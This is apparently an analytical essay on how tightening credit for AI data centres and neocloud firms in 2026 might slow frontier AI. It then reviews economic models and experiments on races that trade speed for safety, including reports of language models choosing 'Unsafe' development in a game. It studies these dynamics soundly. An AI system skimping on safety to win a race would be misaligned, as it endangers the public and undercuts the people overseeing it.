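Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together spent about $97 billion on capital investment in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would for the first time be more than the cash these companies generate from operations. The projected shortfall is $93.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

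Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have borrowed about $500 billion since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). They also lease data centres that other firms build with borrowed money. Leasing lets them expand without putting all the debt in their own accounts, but they may still have to pay if a project fails. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that such arrangements can hide how much a company might owe.

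The first clear sign of trouble was a fall in new lending. According to Financial Times figures cited by Mills, AI-related debt issuance fell 80%, from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Large bond sales come at irregular intervals, so comparing two months may exaggerate the change.

In late September, concern centred on Oracle, which had borrowed heavily to build data centres. *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* (Peck, 2026) describes how Oracle's difficulties revived wider worries about data-centre debt. By mid-October, about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle campus were in what Mills calls stressed territory, which usually means investors doubt they will be fully repaid.

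Concern then spread to the neoclouds. In mid-October, Barclays downgraded companies in the sector, Gartner published its warning, and shares in data-centre and cloud companies fell heavily (Kobie, 2026, *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*). CoreWeave's shares dropped 15.5% before recovering somewhat, and the yield on its bonds rose above 15%. Firmus, a neocloud backed by Nvidia, shelved a share offering that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, confirmed that his bank was tightening credit.

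Lenders were still financing some companies, however. Ehsan's *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* (27 October 2026) reports that corporate bond sales had already broken the record set during the pandemic. JRJ's *AI债务融资激增* (2026) reports that technology giants raised tens of billions of dollars in the last week of October alone. In the same period, yields on some AI bonds and loans reached 10% or more, and insurance against default by Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle rose to cost about as much as it does for far riskier borrowers. The trading firm Citadel Securities worried that the trillions of dollars companies still planned to borrow might be more than investors were willing to lend, though it did not predict an imminent credit crunch.

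Share prices kept falling, and by 20 November the Nasdaq had lost all its gains for the year. On 7 December, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose between 0.7% and 5.1%, while CoreWeave, Oracle and two other neoclouds, Nebius and IREN, fell. Prior (2026) explains in *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* that investors were moving to companies that could pay for AI themselves.

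By then, some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded around 18%, compared with about 5% for similar American government bonds. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price, so it rises when the price falls. A bond that will repay $109 in a year yields 9% if it costs $100, and 18% if it costs about $92. New lenders would want a similar return from CoreWeave, though it does not pay 18% on money it borrowed earlier.

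Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in equal instalments over five years, after which the chips are worthless. At 8% interest, an assumed rate for easier times, it must pay about $250 million a year. At 18%, it must pay about $320 million, so it needs 28% more in rent to cover the loan. That increase would cancel roughly nine months of improvement in the computing power a dollar buys.

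CoreWeave sold shares instead. The trading firm Jane Street agreed to invest another $3 billion, after $1 billion in April, according to CFi.CN's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调* (2026). Selling shares avoids interest payments, but it reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company, and they may not keep accepting this.

### Lower forecasts

Two research firms cut their forecasts in the last weeks of 2026. In November, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) gives three reasons: leading AI developers were adding revenue more slowly, money for infrastructure was harder to get, and 5.8 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity was behind schedule. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion a gigawatt, the delayed sites would cost about $240 billion.

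Bloomberg Intelligence, the news company's research arm, made a larger cut in December and now expects neoclouds to spend $754.8 billion from 2027 to 2030. Yam News' *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成* (2026) gives the earlier forecast for neoclouds as $1.27 trillion. A fall from that figure to $754.8 billion is 41%, which is consistent with the cut of about 40% that all the reports describe. CFi.CN adds that the forecast also covers data-centre developers.

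The cut to the neocloud forecast removes about $515 billion of spending over four years. Analysts expect hyperscalers to spend around $4.6 trillion over the same period, so the two groups together would spend about 9% less than under the old neocloud forecast. The effect on computing power could be smaller, because hyperscalers rent some of their capacity from neoclouds and the two totals may overlap.

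Bloomberg Intelligence also lowered its forecasts for data-centre spending by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon, partly because politicians had become keener to restrict construction after the American midterm elections. It expects the combined capital expenditure of neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow about 40% in 2027 and less than 10% in 2028. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo said in early December that growth in hyperscalers' AI spending might have peaked.

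None of these forecasts predicts a fall in total spending. Even SemiAnalysis's lower figure for 2030 is more than twice what Nvidia's data-centre business now earns in a year. But compute has grown mostly because budgets have grown, so AI timelines could lengthen if spending only grows more slowly.

### Whether demand is weakening

The two firms disagree about the cause. Bloomberg Intelligence blames expensive credit, permits and construction delays, and Prior says its analysts saw no weakening in demand. SemiAnalysis also mentions credit and delays, but partly blames slower revenue growth at AI developers. If credit is the main problem, customers are still willing to pay, and companies with cash can build what neoclouds cannot. But if demand is the problem, the income that pays for research will also fall short, and cheaper loans will not help much.

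There is good evidence that customers still want more compute than they can get. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that chip rental companies had customers lined up for years, even as analysts trimmed their forecasts. Andrew Feldman, head of the chipmaker Cerebras, told an interviewer in December that capital was the main bottleneck. Turbines and electrical equipment were also scarce, and some projects in Wyoming were flying in electricians from Denver. Feldman has a financial interest in the industry, because Cerebras sells chips to it.

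Rents also support this, although people in the industry disagree about how they are changing. Elon Musk had written that rents were rising for large clusters of chips and falling for small ones. Feldman thought they were rising almost everywhere because memory had become more expensive. More expensive memory does not raise the cost of running a chip that a neocloud already owns, so if rents for old chips are rising too, customers must be willing to pay more for them, perhaps because new ones cost so much. Chips that earn money for longer would help neoclouds repay their loans and give lenders better security.

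The evidence on the other side comes mainly from companies that use AI. OpenAI's sales fell short of its plans. Mills reports that some businesses are cutting costs by switching to models that have downloadable weights and need less compute. Ioannis Antonoglou, a co-founder of the AI developer Reflection AI, thinks businesses may need one or two decades to redesign their work around AI. If so, many of the chips bought today will wear out before most potential customers are ready.

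So far, the evidence fits a shortage of credit better than a shortage of customers. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter when AI lending collapsed, and Nvidia sold more than ever. But customers often sign contracts long before they pay, so a fall in demand during the autumn might not appear in sales figures until 2027.

### How a pullback would reach the frontier

The companies that build frontier models differ in how much they depend on lenders and investors. So do the companies that supply their compute.

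| Company | Main sources of money | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Profits, with growing use of bonds | Still able to borrow; small cuts to forecasts for Microsoft and Amazon |
| Oracle | Profits and heavy borrowing | Investors doubtful about some of its data-centre loans |
| CoreWeave and other neoclouds | Debt and sales of shares | New debt very expensive |
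| Anthropic | Customers and earlier investment | More cash coming in than going out, but large commitments to neoclouds |
| OpenAI | Customers and new investment | Sales below plan and a smaller funding round |

Google DeepMind is probably the safest of the leading developers because its parent, Alphabet, earns huge sums from advertising. The five large cloud companies fund most of their spending without borrowing. If they could not borrow, cutting their capital expenditure by about 12% would close the projected gap for 2026. Oracle would probably have to cut much more than the average, and the others less.

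Anthropic depends indirectly on credit. It has promised $80 billion to the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda, but a neocloud usually has to buy chips and equip buildings before its customers start paying rent. A signed contract helps the neocloud borrow, though lenders still have to believe that both it and its customer will survive. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. If one failed, creditors could sell its chips or another company could take over the contract, but its unbuilt data centres might never open.

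Suppose again that a developer has 100 units of compute, half of them for research, and plans to have 250 a year later. It expects a quarter of the extra 150 units to come from neoclouds, but 40% of that part does not arrive. The developer then has 235 units, 6% fewer than planned. If its customers still need 125 units, research gets 110 instead of 125, a loss of 12%. Research loses a larger share than the total because the developer has contracts to supply its customers. But at the planned rate of growth, the developer would be less than two months behind.

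A longer pullback would do more damage, but most of it would come later. Existing chips would keep running, and companies would usually finish nearly complete data centres, as British railway companies finished lines after the crash of 1845. Nvidia's supply commitments, mainly orders for components and manufacturing capacity, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter. These commitments equal about three years of its costs at current sales, so Nvidia has a strong reason to cut prices instead of leaving chips unsold. Lower prices would partly offset smaller budgets.

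Projects that still need a loan to buy chips would be hurt first, since chips can take about six months to install once a building is ready. New buildings take about two years, so most of the money that lenders refused in the autumn of 2026 would have added computing power in 2028. This fits the warning by UBS analysts about American capacity for that year.

A developer that ran out of money would have to cut research much sooner. It could move rented chips from experiments to paying customers within weeks, or give up the chips when its contracts allowed. Without investors, Anthropic would have been $1.1 billion short in 2025 before paying for any research compute, because its revenue did not cover its staff, its other running costs and the compute for its customers. By the autumn of 2026, its revenue covered all its current costs, but OpenAI was still raising money, which had become much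 harder.

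## What economic theory says about races

A developer that cuts its research to save money risks losing its place to a rival. Economists have studied such competition since the 1970s, first in models of patent races and recently in models of AI. Most of these models predict that close rivals develop a technology sooner than a single company or several companies acting together would. Their predictions differ for races in which one company has a clear lead. For AI, the largest estimates of how much competition speeds up development depend mainly on how dangerous it is to go fast, not on the extra money that competition brings into research.

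### Why more rivals can bring discovery forward

In the simplest model of a patent race, identical companies look for the same invention, and the first to find it takes the whole prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumed that each company pays for its research at the start. Spending more raises its chance of success in any given year, although beyond some point each extra dollar adds less. Discovery is partly luck, so a company that spends little can still win.

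When a rival joins, each company spends less, because it is less likely to win. But more companies are now trying, which outweighs the lower spending, so somebody makes the discovery sooner on average. If n companies each succeed at a rate of h a year, the expected wait in years is

1 / (n × h)

A lone company with a rate of 0.2 per year would take five years on average, while four companies with a rate of 0.1 each would take two and a half. If the rate rises with the square root of spending, a company with half the rate spends a quarter as much, so the four together spend no more than the lone company.

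*Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changed one assumption in Loury's model. Companies pay for research as they go and stop when one of them succeeds. A rival still lowers a company's chance of winning, but also shortens how long the company expects to pay. Each company therefore spends more as rivals join, and discovery comes sooner, as it does in Loury's model. AI developers have both kinds of cost. Short-term chip rental resembles Lee and Wilde's running costs, while a data centre paid for in advance is closer to Loury's model.

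Faster discovery can still be wasteful. In Loury's model, too many companies join the race, and each spends more than would be best for them as a group because it ignores the losses its success would cause its rivals. The speed-up also depends on the companies' chances of success being independent. If all four try the same approach and it doesn't work, they all fail, so the three extra companies have added nothing.

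### What happens when somebody gets ahead

In Loury's model, no company can pull ahead, because past research doesn't affect a company's current chance of success. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) instead assumes that experience improves a company's chances. In its first model, two companies can do research only at the same fixed intensity, and the prize is large enough to repay one of them but not both. If one company has a head start, even of a day, the other drops out immediately.

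To see why, suppose both companies keep going. They lose money at first, but their chances improve, and each would eventually reach a point where continuing was worthwhile even against a rival. The company with the head start reaches that point first and will not quit afterward, so its rival, which still faces a loss, has to quit. Because the rival can foresee this, it never starts.

A follower has more reason to continue if it can leap ahead. Suppose the research has two stages, and the first ends with a breakthrough that either company might make at any time. The follower may make it first, so both may stay in the race. A follower may also continue if the leader can't see what it is doing, because it might catch up before the leader responds. In such races, companies compete hard while they are nearly level and drop out when a rival gets far enough ahead.

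Other models give similar results. In Harris and Vickers (1987), *Racing with Uncertainty*, the leader tries harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also found that both companies work harder if the follower catches up. In an earlier model, Harris and Vickers (1985), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Laboratory results are mixed. Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players made the most effort, while a patent-race experiment also titled *Racing with uncertainty* found only limited support for Harris and Vickers.

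Gilbert's (2006) survey of this research, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, compares the leader to a sailing boat that blocks its rivals' wind and doesn't need more sail as long as nobody can overtake it. But it also describes simulations by Doraszelski in which the leader relies on the knowledge it already has, while the follower spends more to catch up. Small changes in how experience affects the chance of discovery can therefore reverse the prediction.

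The gap between AI developers may affect timelines as much as the number of developers does. The race at the frontier looks fairly close, since even Z.ai was only months behind in mid-2026. New methods such as reasoning models also give followers chances to leap ahead. If one developer pulled years ahead, its rivals might give up, and the leader would then have less reason to hurry. Some rivals would probably stay, though, because AI has no single prize and a developer in third place can still have paying customers.

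### Competition that is too weak or too strong

A company without rivals may be slow to innovate because a new product would replace profits it already earns. Suppose a monopolist earns $8 billion a year from an old product, and a new one that makes it obsolete would earn $10 billion. The monopolist would gain only $2 billion a year by inventing the new product, while a newcomer would gain the full $10 billion. Gilbert credits this argument to the economist Kenneth Arrow.

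The threat of a newcomer can reverse the comparison. Suppose the old product is still good enough to compete with the new one. If a newcomer invents the new product, it earns $5 billion a year and the former monopolist earns $3 billion. If the monopolist invents it first, it earns $10 billion. Winning the race therefore adds $7 billion a year to the monopolist's earnings and $5 billion to the newcomer's, so the monopolist has more reason to invest. Large technology companies may likewise spend heavily on AI to protect their existing businesses, even if they doubt that AI will be profitable.

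Competition can also be too fierce. Loury mentions earlier studies suggesting that research does best somewhere between monopoly and perfect competition. Philippe Aghion and colleagues published the best-known version of this idea in 2005. In data on British companies, they found that patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

Their explanation depends on how close the companies in an industry are. Suppose that a clear leader earns 15, a laggard earns nothing, and level companies earn 10 each if competition is mild but only 2 if it is fierce. Getting ahead then earns a level company an extra 5 under mild competition and 13 under fierce competition, so fierce competition makes it try harder. Catching up earns a laggard 10 under mild competition but only 2 under fierce competition, so fierce competition discourages it. As competition increases,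 the extra effort by level companies leaves more industries with a clear leader and a discouraged laggard, and eventually innovation falls.

Other evidence fits the upside-down U only loosely. Gilbert found little sign that monopolies produce more new products, and some sign that competitive industries do. Gilbert also found modest evidence that large companies do more to find cheaper ways of making existing products, since they can apply each saving to more output. AI developers do both kinds of research. Studies of ordinary industries are also a weak guide to the handful of companies at the frontier of AI.

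### Speed at the cost of safety

Patent-race models leave out the possibility that the winner's invention harms everybody. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman added this possibility in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes their model and extends it.

Each developer has a capability, which reflects its talent and money, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, and a disaster leaves everybody with nothing. If there is no disaster, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − e, where e is the developer's "enmity" towards its rivals. If e is 1, a developer thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

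Suppose that all developers know one another's capabilities, and that the leader's capability is Δ higher than the runner-up's. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so a win would be worth almost s − Δ to it. Losing would be worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up prefers to lose if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

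Extra developers raise the risk of disaster because the two most capable are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 83% with two developers and 92% with five. Bova and colleagues suggest that developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner had to give half of its profits to causes that every developer valued as highly as its own profits, enmity would effectively halve. In the first example, this would double the leader's safety level to 0.8.

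This model contains no dates, and developers can go faster only by doing less safety work. The effect on AI timelines therefore depends on how much safety work slows them down. Suppose a developer spends 50% of its compute on capability research and 5% on safety research. If its pace is proportional to the square root of its capability compute, moving all the safety compute to capability research makes it only about 5% faster. Skipping months of tests before a release might save more time.

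How long developers expect the race to last also matters. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that copy the most successful behaviour. The final prize is worth 10,000, and each step is worth 4. If the race takes 100 steps, the prize adds 100 per step, and ignoring safety becomes the dominant behaviour unless a disaster is very likely. If it takes a million steps, the prize adds only 0.01 per step, and safe developers do better at a moderately high level of risk that would still favour unsafe developers in the short race. Predictions of short AI timelines could therefore be partly self-fulfilling, because developers who expect the prize soon have more reason to hurry.

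Rivalry can also remove a normal reason for caution. When an investment is very uncertain, it is usually better to wait and learn more. Tan's *The Suicide Region* treats AI investment as a race in which a country that waits may lose to its rival, and uses this to explain why the United States and China are speeding up their investment despite the uncertainty.

### Three labs and a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how many months such a race might save. The model uses the same equation for progress as Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*. It covers only a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It does not estimate how competition affects when this period starts.

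Three labs have equal compute, which doubles every six months. Each chooses a fixed research share, the part of its compute that it uses to develop stronger models. Safety research gets 5% of the compute and customers get the rest. If there is no catastrophe, every lab ends up with a valuable business, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much as that business. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

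A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Going slower gives safety research more time, which makes every later stage less dangerous, but it also means living with dangerous systems for longer. In Gan's baseline, the first effect is larger, so delay reduces the total danger.

Each lab compares the danger it avoids by waiting another month with what the month would cost. Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. If the labs choose one pace together, they accept an extra month whenever it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, because a month's delay makes their future profits worth 0.25% less. A lab that chooses alone requires a reduction of

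N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much each month's lead improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The discount rate is multiplied by three because a lab that slows down alone avoids only a third of the danger that all three labs could avoid together, but bears the full loss from its own delay. The rest of the sum is the value of taking the prize from rivals.

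| Situation | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

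Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs have a research share of 50%, then set κ so that they would choose it. The model therefore can't show that competition makes labs go this fast. It shows that if labs go this fast despite so much danger, impatience and indifference to the danger they cause one another can't fully explain it. A large reward for being early could explain the rest.

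The 69 months reflects a decision to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If delay taught the labs nothing about safety, Gan's common rule would not slow them down at all. The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule allows a research share of 0.72%, and Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff period then gives about 48 months. With Gan's baseline numbers, that formula is

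T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50% / x))

where T is in months and x is the research share. Halving the research share from 50% to 25% moves arrival only from 18 months to 22.1. The pace at any given level of ability falls by just 29%, and the labs' compute keeps growing while they wait. Raising the share from 50% to 95% saves only 3.4 months. To stretch the takeoff period to 69 months, the labs have to cut their research more than 800-fold.

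Gan's model assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the labs do, so it leaves out the investment that competition attracts, one of the main ways competition could affect AI timelines. The model's formula can give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If rivalry had doubled each lab's compute, removing the extra compute would have the same effect as halving the research share, so the takeoff period would again last 22.1 months. If rivalry had instead doubled the growth rate of compute, from one doubling a year to two, the takeoff period without rivalry would last about 22.5 months. Either effect could be larger over the longer period before takeoff begins.

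A single lab can do little to slow the frontier. If one of the three labs cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, which delays them by only about two months. Voluntary promises that do not limit speed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, do not slow the race in Gan's model.

### When rivals might slow down together

In Gan's model, labs choose their pace once and never respond to what their rivals do later. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety advances at a constant speed g, a fraction of the companies' top speed. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety, and the danger may grow as that gap widens.

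In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's profits grow at rate α as it advances and shrink at rate β as its rival advances. They compare racing, in which both companies always go at top speed, with pacing, in which both advance together at the same speed as safety. They summarise the danger of racing in one number, the effective hazard.

| Effective hazard | What rational companies may do |
|---|---|
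| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Race or pace |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pace |

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of top speed, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so neither has a reason to slow down. Between 0.5 and 1, both would earn more by pacing, but each prefers to race if it expects the other to race. Above 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is no longer rational for both.

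In the middle range, two equally dangerous races could therefore produce very different AI timelines, depending on what each company expects the other to do. If safety advances at half of top speed, companies that start level with it and then pace themselves to it would take twice as long to reach a given ability as companies that race. Faster safety research would shorten that wait and make pacing easier to sustain. But pacing may never begin if the companies are already far ahead of safety, because they would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up.

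Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose each company releases its models six months after developing them, and rivals can't see them until then. If safety advances at half of top speed, a company that secretly starts racing gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it can't remove that lead. In the middle range, pacing can survive only if the delay before release is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work within the companies, such as METR, could in effect shorten that delay.

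All this assumes that both companies know how dangerous AI is. In reality, a company that believes the danger is low might race while a rival that believes it is high wants to go more slowly.

### Why a race might not speed up the frontier

Loury and Gan both assume that a new rival brings its own resources. Advanced chips are scarce, so a new AI developer may instead take some from the others. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources that companies divide between speed and safety. As the number of companies increases, they put more of the pool into speed, which raises both total speed and the risk of catastrophe.

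When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect success to be bad for them on average. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

But total speed can rise while the leading developer slows down. Suppose Gan's three labs merged and used all their chips on one project. With the same research share, the merged lab would have three times the research compute, and under Gan's formula, the takeoff period would fall from 18 months to 12.5. The merged lab would be slower than the racing labs only if it cut its research share from 50% to below 17%, which it might well do with no rivals to beat. Splitting chips therefore speeds up discovery if progress comes from many independent attempts, as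 in Loury's model, but delays it if progress depends on the size of the largest effort.

Secrecy leads labs to duplicate each other's work, which adds to the losses from splitting resources. If 40% of a lab's experiments (an assumed figure) only repeated what its rivals already knew, learning their results would let it do two-thirds more useful research with the same compute. With square-root returns, its pace would rise by 29%. Stronger patents might not solve the problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that stronger patents can slow disclosure when research is expensive, because inventors gain more by waiting to add further results before they apply.

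When labs can copy each other, they duplicate less work, but the prize for winning is also smaller. Gilbert notes that when an inventor can't stop others from using similar methods, more competition usually lowers the return on research. In Gan's model, cutting the prize by two-thirds lowers the research share of three racing labs from 50% to about 8% and lengthens takeoff from 18 months to 29. Labs that saw little danger in speed would slow down less.

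Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that reducing the number of competitors can help in some circumstances. In Gan's baseline, too, labs race harder when there are more of them. But if each extra lab adds as much danger as the existing ones, labs may reduce their research shares as their number grows. The total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

Gan also finds a way to slow the race without reducing the number of labs. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, so working faster would no longer help a lab win the prize. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so each would take full account of the danger its work added. The labs would then choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

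This result leaves out the main reason to expect publication to speed up research, which is that sharing would prevent much of the duplicated work. Gan assumes that three labs that share everything, each with a research share of 50%, still take 18 months. If sharing were as effective as a merger, the same effort would take 12.5 months, and publication would delay the frontier only if the labs cut their research by more than two-thirds. Gan also points out that real publication would be incomplete. A lab that published late would keep a head start, some research would stay private, and foreign rivals could use the findings too.

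## Evidence from experiments and real races

Experiments show how people respond to a rival. In a real race, we know when somebody finished, but nobody can rerun the race without the rival to see how much longer the work would have taken.

### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine. Players also earned points in each round:

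| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player chooses Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who had moved furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe.

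The main analysis covers 338 people. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but the players were not. A player's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

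This behaviour lowered players' expected scores. At a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always chose Unsafe would expect about 27 points each, compared with 59 for two who always chose Safe. At 90%, the players who always chose Unsafe would expect only 7.

The rules partly explain this, because even the smallest lead wins the whole prize. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A single Unsafe round is enough to win, and at a maximum risk of 60% it carries only a 6.7% chance of a setback. Choosing Unsafe once has an expected payoff of about 103 points, compared with 59 for choosing Safe throughout. Few real markets reward such a small lead so heavily.

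The effect in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people less careful, is one of its weaker results. The researchers found it while exploring the data, not in a planned test. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what the player did in the first round. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

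Players responded more clearly to what their rival had just done. If the rival had chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it next were about 2.3 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. But in the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the effect of the rival's last choice was much smaller and might have been chance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs in which both players were already inclined to choose Unsafe.

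### Language models playing the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. For three small Gemini models, it ranged from 73% to 83%. People were in the middle at 56%.

The averages hide very different ways of playing. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its choices depended on the stated risk far more than people's did. Several models tended to repeat a few patterns. When the researchers sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, people used all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was less predictable, and just over half of its races fitted none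 of the eleven.

Instructions could matter more than the rules of the game. Pham and colleagues told some models that their company's executive disliked risk and others that the executive loved it. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A developer that let AI agents make such decisions could therefore get safe or unsafe behaviour from the same system.

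It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Several of the seven models in the main comparison are stronger than Qwen and may have understood more.

Races with three to five players also help explain why the effect of falling behind is hard to measure. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, much as the theory of desperate followers predicts. With a bold executive, the order reversed, and leaders chose Unsafe 63% of the time, compared with 50% for those in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because choosing Unsafe puts a company in front, so the leaders include more of the players who would take risks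 anyway. The human data have the same problem, since winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

These games suggest that people can act dangerously because of what a rival does, even if they have no particular liking for risk. But every player had a rival, so the results cannot show how much more careful people would have been alone. The games also put only the player who took the risk in danger, whereas a serious AI accident could hurt every company and many other people.

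The games cannot measure the speed of research, because the experimenters chose to make unsafe development 50% faster. To learn how much time a real company saves by skipping a test, or how much more it spends because of a rival, we need evidence from races in which the competitors had to discover something.

### The Manhattan Project

The American effort to build an atomic bomb began with fear of a rival. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt set up a committee, but its first grant was only $6,000. Officials doubted that a bomb would work, and fear of Germany did not make the project urgent until British scientists concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943.

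The US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The project cost about $2 billion, and in its most expensive year it took about 0.4% of American GDP. Because time mattered more than money, its managers built plants for several methods of producing bomb material before they knew which was best. Working on alternatives also protected the project when one approach failed. In 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos found that their main design for a plutonium bomb would not work, and they switched to another that some of them were already studying.

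Germany was hardly racing to build an atomic bomb after 1942, when its officials decided against an industrial effort. Its scientists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little Germany had done. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos because the original reason for the work no longer existed. Almost everyone else stayed, and the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, later testified that its staff had never worked harder for speed than after Germany surrendered. The war with Japan continued, and the project had plants, staff and a goal within reach.

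Later bomb programmes give some idea of how long the work might have taken with less urgency. The United States tested a bomb about three years after the army took over the project. The Soviet Union started a crash programme in August 1945 and tested a bomb four years later, with help from spies. Britain decided to build one in January 1947 and took almost six years, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and everybody knew by then that a bomb was possible. Britain was also much poorer than the United States, so urgency explains only part of the difference.

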